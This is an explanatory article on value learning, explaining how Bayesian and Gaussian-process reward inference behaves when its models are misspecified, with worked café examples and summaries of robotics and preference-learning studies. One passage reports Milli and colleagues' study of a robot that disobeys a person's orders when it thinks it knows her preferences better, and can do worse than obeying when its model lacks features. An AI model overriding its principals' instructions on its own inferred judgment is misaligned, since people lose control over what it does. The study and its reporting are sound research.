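# Can nonparametric priors protect value learning from model misspecification?

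## What is value learning, and what does it assume?

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person wants from their behaviour, choices or other evidence, so that a machine can act on it. Researchers usually attempt it because people can rarely write down their preferences in full. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested in 2019 that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents Bayesian inference about rewards as one way to apply these principles.

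Value learning needs a model of the person, and that model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Nonparametric priors, which let the space of possible rewards grow with the data, remedy some of this misspecification.

### Rewards, policies and plans

Most work in the field describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount rate. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

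A model of a small town has four states: home, park, square and café. Each morning Ana leaves home and walks either to the park, where her outing ends, or to the square. From the square, the only path leads to the café, where the outing also ends. Every transition here is certain, though in general transitions can be random.

A reward function assigns each state a number for how much Ana values being there. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward Ana can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. If γ is 0.9 and Ana values the café at 2 and everything else at 0, then walking to the square has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62,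 because the café is two steps away.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*). The answer is not unique, because infinitely many reward functions might make the same policy optimal (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*). For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything Ana does.

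### Bayes' rule for rewards

If the data leave many rewards standing, it makes sense to return a probability distribution over them. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this approach in 2007. They start from a prior P(R) over reward functions, treat the observed actions D as evidence, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

The term P(D | R) is the likelihood, and it needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward function into probabilities of actions. The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially likelier:

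P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b open to the person in state s. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better action: at 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect optimality. Ramachandran and Amir assume in addition that the person is trying to maximise total reward, not exploring, and that her policy does not change over time. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of separate actions together. The learner also needs the transition function, since without it there are no Q-values to compute. (Each new candidate reward calls for a fresh round of planning, which makes the method expensive.)

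Suppose the learner's prior gives probability one half to each of two rewards for Ana. One assigns 2 to the café and 0 everywhere else, and the other assigns 2 to the park and 0 everywhere else. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the learner sees Ana walk to the square.

| Candidate reward | Q* of walking to the square | Q* of walking to the park | Probability of the square | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
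| Café | 1.62 | 0 | 0.835 | 0.5 | 0.855 |
| Park | 0 | 1.80 | 0.142 | 0.5 | 0.145 |

The probability of the square under the café reward is exp(1.62) / (exp(1.62) + exp(0)), or 0.835. The posterior for the café is 0.835 × 0.5 divided by the sum of prior × likelihood over both rewards, or 0.855. After a second identical morning, the posterior rises to about 0.97.

Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator of the likelihood into a single constant, whereas Bajgar and colleagues write it out. The denominator depends on R, and dropping it in Ana's case would slightly change the result after one morning, from 0.855 to 0.835. The exponential form is itself a modelling choice. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 choice "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. Their own version also puts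 a prior on β, so that the learner can infer how reliable the person is.

The prior is a modelling choice too. Ramachandran and Amir give each state an independent reward, uniform between two bounds, when they have no other information. They suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta distribution with peaks at the two extremes for tasks with a goal. For a dungeon game, they used the Ising model from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of neighbouring states so that evidence about one state also informs estimates for those around it. Later work used Gaussian processes to do the same in continuous spaces.

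### Learning from comparisons

Watching Ana walk is slow, and one could simply ask her which of two things she prefers. The usual likelihood for an answer is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | R) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from random utility. Ana perceives each option's reward plus random noise and picks the option with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve common in the study of extremes), the formula follows exactly. The choice probability depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). If Ana values the café at 2 and the park at 0, she names the café with probability 0.88, and she would do the same at 102 and 100. Fixing the reward of one reference option removes this freedom to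 add a constant to every reward.

Developers of language models also use the Boltzmann rule to fit reward models to human judgements, with two answers to one prompt as the options, β = 1 and no planning. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses a framework that treats demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as approximately rational choices from some set. Most of what can go wrong with one kind of evidence can therefore go wrong with the others.

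### Where the model can be wrong

Suppose Ana does not care for coffee. She walks to the square because a friend sits there in the mornings, then wanders on to the café because the path leads there. The learner above becomes 97% sure of the wrong reward after two mornings because its space of candidate rewards does not include one for seeing her friend.

Value learning can also fail because the learner lacks an input that the reward depends on. Suppose Ana likes the café only when it rains, but the learner records places and not weather. Then no assignment of numbers to the four places is correct, even if the learner can choose any numbers. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) give a robotic example in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. A person pushes a robot's arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's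 possible objectives don't include distance from the table. Bobu and colleagues add that a more complex space of objectives is still not guaranteed to cover everything.

The behavioural model can be misspecified even when the reward space is not. Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the most common models are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation (a relative of the Boltzmann rule that also rewards randomness in future choices), and that real behaviour is far more complicated than any of them. People procrastinate, forget and act from habit. They also learn, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods built for uncertain or suboptimal humans still assumed a policy fixed over time.

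Value learning also makes assumptions about the environment's dynamics and about what the person believes those dynamics to be. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, someone travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this infers that they wanted a walk.

The last assumption is about which options the person had. Freedman and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A mistake about the options is easy to catch when the person picks something the robot thought impossible, but the shopper's choice gives no sign of a mistake because the robot already counted the expensive pack as an option.

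A prior over rewards can widen the space of rewards, but it can only partly correct errors in the inputs. If the data include the weather, a flexible prior can let the learner discover how Ana's reward depends on it, but no prior can reveal a dependence on something absent from the data. The remaining errors are in the likelihood, which P(R) does not affect. The dynamics enter through Q*, the options enter through the sum in the denominator, and the behavioural model is the formula itself.

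*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the classes of functions are too small to represent their targets, from behavioural misspecification, where the assumed decision model did not generate the behaviour. In the behavioural case, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own, so richer function classes and more data may only bring the learner closer to the wrong reward.

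### Parametric and nonparametric priors

A parametric prior is a probability distribution over a fixed number of parameters that describe a reward, such as one weight for coffee and one for greenery. More data make the estimates of these two weights more precise but never add a third weight.

A nonparametric prior is a distribution over an infinite-dimensional space, such as a space of functions of continuous position, so the fitted reward can become more complex as data arrive. Gaussian processes are priors over functions, and Dirichlet processes let the number of clusters grow with the data.

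Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, contrast this approach, in which a single model adapts its complexity, with the older habit of fitting several models of different sizes and choosing the best. A parametric prior can still be broad. Ana's town has four states, so a prior over four numbers already covers every reward that depends on the state alone, and an infinite-dimensional prior would add nothing there. An infinite-dimensional prior could help when states are continuous or too numerous to list, and a designer would otherwise rely on a few hand-picked features.

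The four-number prior allows for the possibility that Ana values seeing her friend in the square. But she cannot reach the café without crossing the square, and her choice at home depends only on 0.9 R(square) + 0.81 R(café) − 0.9 R(park). The learner therefore cannot tell whether she comes for the friend or the coffee, however many mornings it observes. With the wider prior, the learner is uncertain instead of confidently wrong, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the prior was meant to protect against.

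### What protection could mean

If a narrow space of rewards leaves out the right one, a wider space is necessary for the posterior to converge to it as data accumulate, but not sufficient. Hjort, Holmes and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bayesian Nonparametrics* that some nonparametric constructions are inconsistent, meaning that they fail to uncover the truth even as the data grow.

A more modest hope is that the learner will be uncertain when it is wrong, so that it can ask or hold back. The two-candidate learner fails this test, but the four-number learner passes it on the question of friend or coffee.

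One might instead care only that the machine chooses acceptable actions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. This is reassuring as long as the posterior can be trusted. A machine that wrongly infers that Ana wants coffee will still serve her well if it walks her to the square. But if it has a car and a new road bypasses the square, it will take that road every morning, and Ana will no longer see her friend.

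In experiments, too, a learner can achieve one of these aims without the other. Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations in small grid worlds, had the learner assume the wrong set of options, and measured confidence and regret separately. Regret was the reward lost by acting on the distorted belief instead of the one a correct model would have produced. Some kinds of error tended to make the learner overconfident and others underconfident, but the median regret was zero for every kind because the shift in belief was usually too small to change the best plan. A few cases had very high regret. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the learner was underconfident but still acted badly, with a regret of 0.666.

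*Defensive Model Expansion for Robust Bayesian Inference* (2025) adds a nonparametric component to ordinary statistical models but does not present it as a complete solution to misspecification. For value learning, the question is how much a prior can help if it can widen only the space of rewards and the rest of the model is somewhat wrong. Does it lead the learner to the right reward, make the learner doubt the wrong one, or at least keep the learner's actions acceptable?

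## What goes wrong when the true reward is outside the hypothesis space?

If the hypothesis space leaves out the true reward, more data still narrow the posterior, but around a wrong reward. Which wrong reward that is depends on the mix of situations in the data.

### A missing feature

Suppose Ana likes coffee and dislikes crowds. Let x1 be 1 for an outing with coffee and 0 for one without, and let x2 be 1 for a crowded place and 0 for a quiet one. Her utility is x1 − 2x2, and she chooses between outings by the Bradley-Terry rule. A quiet café (1, 0) has utility 1 and a quiet bench (0, 0) has utility 0, so she picks the café with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1), or 73.1%. A crowded café (1, 1) has utility −1, so she picks it over the bench 26.9% of the time.

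The learner's model includes only coffee. It gives each outing the utility w × x1, so both comparisons look alike to it: an outing worth w against an outing worth 0. It has to predict the same probability for both, and the best-fitting w simply matches how often Ana picks the café overall:

w = log(share / (1 − share))

The table shows the result after 10,000 choices, with a flat prior on w.

| Comparisons where the café is quiet | Café chosen overall | Fitted w | 95% interval |
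|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 90% | 68.5% | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| 10% | 31.5% | −0.78 | −0.82 to −0.73 |

Ana's tastes are the same in every row. The standard error is about 0.02 in every row, so the intervals look equally trustworthy. With a hundred times as much data, the intervals would be ten times narrower but centred on the same numbers. Only the first row recovers the true weight on coffee, but its data include no crowded cafés, so the learner would send Ana to one.

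### Why the posterior becomes confident

The usual measure of how far a model is from the truth is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one yes-or-no choice it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where p is the true probability of a yes and q is the model's. It is zero when the two agree. With equal numbers of quiet and crowded cafés, w = 0 has an average divergence of 0.111 per choice from Ana's real behaviour, and w = 1 has 0.231. Each choice therefore adds about 0.12, on average, to the log of the odds on w = 0 over w = 1. If Ana picks the café in exactly 50 of 100 comparisons, a learner that started with even odds now puts them at about 160,000 to one. But w = 0 is wrong too. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, and Bobu and colleagues make the same complaint about methods that track uncertainty: they ask which hypothesis is correct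 and never whether any of them is.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true parameter if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the posterior typically shrinks to the point in the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) explain in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) had already shown that the posterior concentrates in this way in infinite-dimensional models too.

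Berk's set can also contain several points, and then the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose the learner allows only w = 1 and w = −1, and half the cafés are crowded. The two weights are equally far from the truth. The log odds on w = 1 go up by 1 each time Ana picks the café and down by 1 each time she picks the bench, so they follow a random walk. After 10,000 choices, there is about a 96% chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one of the weights, with either weight equally likely. If it keeps watching, it will eventually become just as sure of the other. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, later gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even if the model is wrong.

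The interval can be unreliable even as a statement about the closest point. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model wrongly assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, a 95% credible interval for the mean contains the true mean only 49% of the time, however large the sample. If the true standard deviation is less than 1, the interval is too wide.

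### How the mix of data picks the reward

For comparisons, the theory matches the café table exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the KL divergence from the person's real choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If some reward in the space reproduces those probabilities, the weights don't matter with unlimited data. Otherwise, the learned reward depends on which pairs are chosen for comparison.

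When the true reward is outside the hypothesis space, training can make a model worse than it was at the start. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way of training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities imply a reward for each response, so DPO can represent only the rewards that the model's parameters can produce. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, and near its starting point it can imply only rewards of the form α, −α and 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes α positive because the first is better. The second response is then ranked last, although it is the best, and the model's average reward falls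 below where it started.

This happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry rule perfectly. The example has only three responses and one parameter, and the analysis assumes that training keeps the model close to its starting point, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often it does. To address the problem, Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables that widen the space of rewards. Their version consistently beat ordinary DPO at matching human preferences held out from training.

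### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that accurate predictions of people's behavior are weak evidence that a learner has inferred their reward correctly. The learner in the 50% row, for example, correctly predicts that Ana will choose the café half the time, but that is weak evidence that it has learned what she wants. Machine learning is good at predicting observed variables, whereas a reward is a latent variable, which never appears in the data and has to be inferred from it. Given enough data and some technical conditions, a correct model will also recover the latent variables, but a misspecified model may not.

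Steinhardt's first illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. The best line through plenty of points on y = x² between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. At x = 3, it predicts 2.8, but the true value is 9. A line fitted between 2 and 3 has a slope of 5, so it makes little sense to ask which slope is the true one. The problem here is that the model is too simple, even though the data are plentiful. Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting, where noise drives the estimate because the model is too complex for the amount of data.

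The second illustration is closer to value learning. An economist infers shoppers' utilities from the drinks they buy but has no record of the temperature, and people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The fitted model might attribute this preference to another variable that varies with temperature. It might become less certain about the utilities. Or it might estimate that they are closer together and explain more of the choice as noise, as happens with Ana when half the cafés are crowded. In each case the model can still predict sales well. Steinhardt argues that a variable isn't a utility function just because the modeler calls it one. He and Evans later applied the argument to inverse reinforcement learning.

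The difference matters once the machine acts, because acting changes the situation. A town that opens only quiet cafés, relying on the 50% learner's prediction, would expect Ana to visit half the time, but she would go 73% of the time. Steinhardt therefore proposes a stricter standard that requires a learner to predict well across many situations that could have arisen, including those an intervention would create. He concedes that it is unclear how to train for this, since nobody observes the situations that didn't arise.

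Rich data are certainly necessary, but no value of w predicts Ana's behaviour in both quiet and crowded cafés, however many of each the learner observes. The fault therefore lies in misspecification and not, as a commenter on the post argued, in data that are too few or not rich enough.

### Too few features or too many

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how such errors affect a robot's actions. A person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the person would prefer. The person knows her reward but sometimes gives a poor order. If the robot's model is right, acting on the posterior mean of the reward is never worse, in expectation, than always obeying.

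Milli and colleagues then simulated a robot with the wrong model. The person chose among 10 actions, each with 10 features, and the true reward was a weighted sum of the features. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, using either too few features or too many. With too few, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. With too many, it obeyed more than it would have under the true model, still did better than blind obedience, and eventually reached the best possible performance. It did so because the larger space still contains the true weights, with zeros for the irrelevant features, so the estimate converges to them. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err towards extra features.

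They also gave the robot a way to detect that features were missing. After one order, a maximum-likelihood robot will agree with that order if any weights make the ordered action the best choice. So the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether it could have agreed with each one separately. If it often could not, it concludes that its features are inadequate and keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

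The test works because few orders can be optimal under a small model. With one feature and ten actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so no weight on the feature would justify ordering any of the other eight. But with ten features and ten actions in general position, every action is best under some weights, so a robot that models ten features would pass the test even if the person cared about twenty.

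### Noticing that no reward fits

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues tested a different way to detect that the true reward is outside the hypothesis space, using a real robot arm with seven joints. Their robot infers the reward weights together with β, the constant in the Boltzmann rule. β comes out high if some reward in the space explains what the person does. If none does, the person's behavior looks erratic under every candidate, so β comes out low, and the robot can ask for help or ignore the input. Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the weight vector must have a fixed length for β to be meaningful.

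The robot's model had three features, which were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a cup of coffee. When they aimed to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they aimed to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the features, the robot spread probability over all the weights and estimated β near its lowest value, correctly signaling that the model was missing something. But from a different starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

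In a study of physical corrections, another 12 people pushed the arm while it moved. The researchers chose what each person should correct, so they knew whether the robot's model included it. The robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed β when the model left out what the person was correcting (p = 0.001), but not when the model included it (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, though they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. This is as one would expect, because ignoring a correction that it can't explain keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

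In Ana's case, the warning sign depends on how many cafés are crowded. Suppose the size of the coffee weight is fixed at 1 and the learner infers β. If half the cafés are crowded, the learner infers a β of 0, which signals a problem. If only a tenth are crowded, it infers a weight of +1 and a β of 0.78, which looks like a slightly careless coffee lover. If the data record crowding, someone could split the choices by it and find rates of 73% in one group and 27% in the other, where the model predicts the same rate for both. If the data don't record crowding, the one-feature model fits the recorded choices perfectly, so no statistical test on them can reveal the error.

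Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise. They expect this to be worse in more expressive spaces, where some hypothesis may always explain the input, so only a large, varied dataset could reveal the error. Their method also cannot distinguish a wrong space of rewards from a wrong model of how people act on them, since both make the person look erratic.

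Later work from Bobu's group has concentrated on a more tractable problem, in which the feature is on the robot's list but the person taught it badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the observation that people who attend to a feature keep it fairly constant across demonstrations. If a feature varies widely, the person either doesn't care about it or forgot it, and the demonstrations alone can't settle which. Their robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations with it in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than asking random questions or passively collecting more data. In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot instead asks people to choose between two movements, which beat the standard method by up to 30.8% in simulation when questions were few. Both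 systems can ask only about features on a list that someone has supplied, so they can ask about the laptop only if "distance to the laptop" is on it.

### A space that always contains the truth

If surplus features do little lasting harm but missing ones can do serious damage, we might hope to start with a hypothesis space wide enough to always contain the truth. A commenter on Steinhardt's post made this argument in general terms, saying that a capable enough Bayesian learner would not stay with a straight line, because it would also consider curves and quickly update towards the one that fits.

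In Ana's case this works if the data record crowding. If the model has a second weight for crowds, the quiet cafés fix the first weight at 1 and the crowded ones fix the sum of the two at −1, so the crowd weight is −2. The mix of quiet and crowded cafés now affects only the precision of the estimates. After 10,000 choices, the standard error on the crowd weight is about 0.045 when half the cafés are quiet and about 0.075 when 90% are. The larger error correctly reflects how rarely the learner has seen Ana face a crowd.

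However, someone first had to think of including crowds in the hypothesis space. A nonparametric prior is meant to remove that step, at least for inputs recorded in the data. But a very wide space can explain almost anything a person does, so a learner that uses one is less likely to notice when the true reward is still outside it.

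## How does a Gaussian process prior widen the space of rewards?

Suppose the data record how many people are in each café, and Ana likes some company but hates crowds. Her reward rises with the number of people and then falls. A model that multiplies the number by a single weight can't represent this, because it always ranks either the emptiest or the fullest café highest. A designer could add a squared term, but would first have to guess that the curve bends. With a Gaussian process (GP) prior, the designer doesn't have to guess, because the learner assumes that Ana's reward is some function of the number of people and infers its shape from the data.

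### Means and kernels

Broderick (2026) teaches the standard definition from Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*: a GP is a collection of random variables, and any finite number of them have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the rewards r(x), one for each possible input x. Two functions determine the whole process. The mean function gives the expected reward at x before any data, and is usually 0. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the rewards at x and x′. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel:

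k(x, x′) = v exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The constant v is the variance of the reward at any one input. The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their rewards are nearly unrelated.

Suppose three cafés have 5, 10 and 30 people in them, and v = 1 and ℓ = 10. If the learner finds out that Ana's reward for the first café is exactly 2, her reward for any other café has a new mean of 2k and a new variance of 1 − k², where k is that café's covariance with the first.

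| People in the café | Covariance with the first café | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The learner now assigns a fairly high probability to Ana enjoying the café with 10 people, but it has almost no information about the one with 30. Both results depend heavily on the length-scale ℓ. If ℓ were 2, the estimate for 10 people would be only 0.09, and if ℓ were 50, the estimate for 30 people would be 1.76. Duvenaud says in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the choice of kernel determines almost all of a GP's generalisation properties.

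If the rewards at several inputs are known, the GP's posterior mean at a new input is k*ᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the vector of known rewards, K holds the covariances among the known inputs, and k* holds their covariances with the new one. A value learner never observes y, so it needs a likelihood that relates rewards to behaviour.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses a GP prior to learn rewards from demonstrations. Its algorithm, GPIRL, starts from a list of features that describe each state, such as the distance to the nearest police car. The reward is an unknown function of these features with a GP prior, so states with similar features tend to have similar rewards, even if they are far apart on the map.

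The kernel gives each feature i its own relevance weight λ_i:

k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σ_i λ_i (x_i − x′_i)²)

If λ_i is near 0, the reward hardly varies with feature i. If λ_i is large, a small change in the feature can change the reward a lot. GPIRL learns these weights from the demonstrations, with a penalty that favours having only a few large ones.

To save computation, GPIRL stores rewards only at a limited set of feature values, called inducing points. Levine and colleagues used the features of every state the demonstrator visited and of some randomly chosen states. The reward at every other state is the GP's mean given the stored rewards, calculated with the matrix formula above.

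The likelihood comes from maximum-entropy IRL, where a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For a single action this gives

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

where Q(s, a) is the reward in s plus the discounted expected V of the next state. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, except that Q now assumes the person will keep choosing noisily later on, instead of acting perfectly from the next step.

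GPIRL then searches for the stored rewards and kernel settings that maximise the log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus the log of the prior. The prior term is larger for simpler functions, so the search selects a complicated reward only if it explains the demonstrations much better. In ordinary GP regression the data provide the outputs, but here the outputs are unknown too, so the prior term can grow without limit as the relevance weights and all the rewards shrink towards zero. Levine and colleagues prevent this by adding a little noise to the positions of the inducing points and penalising kernels that make two of them redundant. The search can also stop at a local optimum, so they restart it a few times from random starting points.

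GPIRL uses only the mean of the GP, so it returns a single reward function rather than a posterior distribution. The GP also supplies variances, and Levine and colleagues suggest using them to avoid states whose reward is uncertain or to request demonstrations there. Without that step, GPIRL widens the space of rewards but does not make the learner act cautiously when its estimate is poor.

### Objectworld and the highway

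The objectworld is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, a negative reward if it is near the first colour only, and zero otherwise. The features are distances to the nearest object of each colour. No weighted sum of these distances gives this pattern, because being close to the first colour is good or bad depending on whether the second is also close.

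Levine and colleagues measured how much true reward each method's best policy lost, both in the grid where it learned and in four new ones. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one. With 32 demonstrations, it still did so when they raised the number of colours from 2 to 12, so that most of the features were irrelevant to the reward. Maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward and FIRL, an earlier nonlinear method, both did worse throughout. FIRL assumes a perfect demonstrator, so it learned an overcomplicated reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes were optimal.

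The second test used a simulated three-lane highway. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible but never exceeded double the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. When the features were distances sorted into bins, GPIRL did only modestly better than the older methods on the road where it learned, but much better on new roads. The older methods' rewards were adequate for the first road but relied on the wrong features, which is the kind of failure Steinhardt warned about.

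Levine and colleagues chose both tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and they expect the linear method to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are already known. The simulated demonstrators also followed the assumed likelihood exactly, so the behavioural model had no error. Human drivers were a harder test because they made mistakes of their own, but GPIRL still captured the police rule more accurately than the other methods from at most 16 demonstrations. However, the drivers were following a rule the researchers had chosen, and it depended only on features in the list.

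### Other GP models of demonstrations

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, gave each action its own GP over states, so the reward can depend on what the person does as well as where she is. They treat an observed choice as a set of comparisons, in which the person prefers the chosen action a to an alternative b with probability

Φ((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ))

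where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and σ is the amount of noise. For a fixed kernel, finding the most probable reward is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum as GPIRL's can.

In small grid worlds, Qiao and Beling's learner reached the teacher's goal more often than Ng and Russell's linear method, especially when it had few demonstrations. They also simulated an underpowered car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The learner observed the teacher's behaviour in only half of the car's possible states, yet its policy escaped about as quickly as the teacher's. On a 30 by 30 grid, finding a policy took 35 seconds with the inferred reward and 75 seconds with the linear method's reward. Qiao and Beling hypothesise that the inferred reward contains extra guidance along the way. If so, it differs from the teacher's own reward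 even though it leads to the right behaviour.

People rarely demonstrate bad outcomes, so a GP's estimates for bad states tend to stay near the prior mean, as in the example of the café with 30 people. Lee, Choi and Oh address this with a GP method that also learns from negative demonstrations, which are examples of what not to do.

A single GP with a standard kernel can struggle when similar features have very different rewards. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* with a "binary world", where every cell is red or blue and the features are the colours of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 block. The reward is +1 if exactly four are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise. Recolouring one cell can therefore reverse the reward, while two blocks that differ in eight cells can have the same reward.

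Their deep GP passes the features through one or more hidden layers, each a GP, before a final GP produces the reward. During training, the hidden layers move blocks with the same reward close together. GPIRL and the deep version both performed satisfactorily in the world where they learned, but the deep version did significantly better in new worlds. It can still use only the nine colours it was given.

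### Learning from comparisons

GPs also suit comparisons, and the calculation is simpler because it involves no planning. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) put a GP prior on a hidden utility f and assume that a person prefers option A to option B with probability Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)). This closely resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but with normal noise instead of Gumbel noise. Finding the most probable utilities is again a convex problem. Chu and Ghahramani approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on that solution, then choose σ and the kernel's settings to maximise the approximate probability of the data.

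Suppose the learner knows nothing about the three cafés and asks Ana once whether she prefers the one with 5 people or the one with 30. She picks the first. With the same kernel and 2σ² = 1, the probability that she would also prefer the café with 10 people to the one with 30 rises from 50% to 71%. If the three rewards were unrelated under the prior, the probability would rise only to 61%, because her answer would lower the estimated reward of the café with 30 people without raising that of the café with 10.

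When the learner predicts a new answer, it adds its uncertainty about the two utilities to the noise, so the prediction moves towards 50% for options unlike any it has asked about. A fitted linear model with precisely known weights instead extrapolates just as confidently to a café with 300 people as to one with 10.

The uncertainty can also guide the choice of questions. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, have a robot show two movements and ask which is better. It picks the pair with the largest value of

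H(answer | data) − E_f[H(answer | f)]

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is small when the person, whatever her utility function, would find the question easy.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that played a version of mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets secret scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and learned the reward as a function of shot speed and angle. A linear reward over these two features is always highest at an extreme, so a robot maximizing it could never aim for a target in the middle. Each person answered 15 questions for each method.

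| Method | Accuracy on new questions | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GP, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| GP, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |

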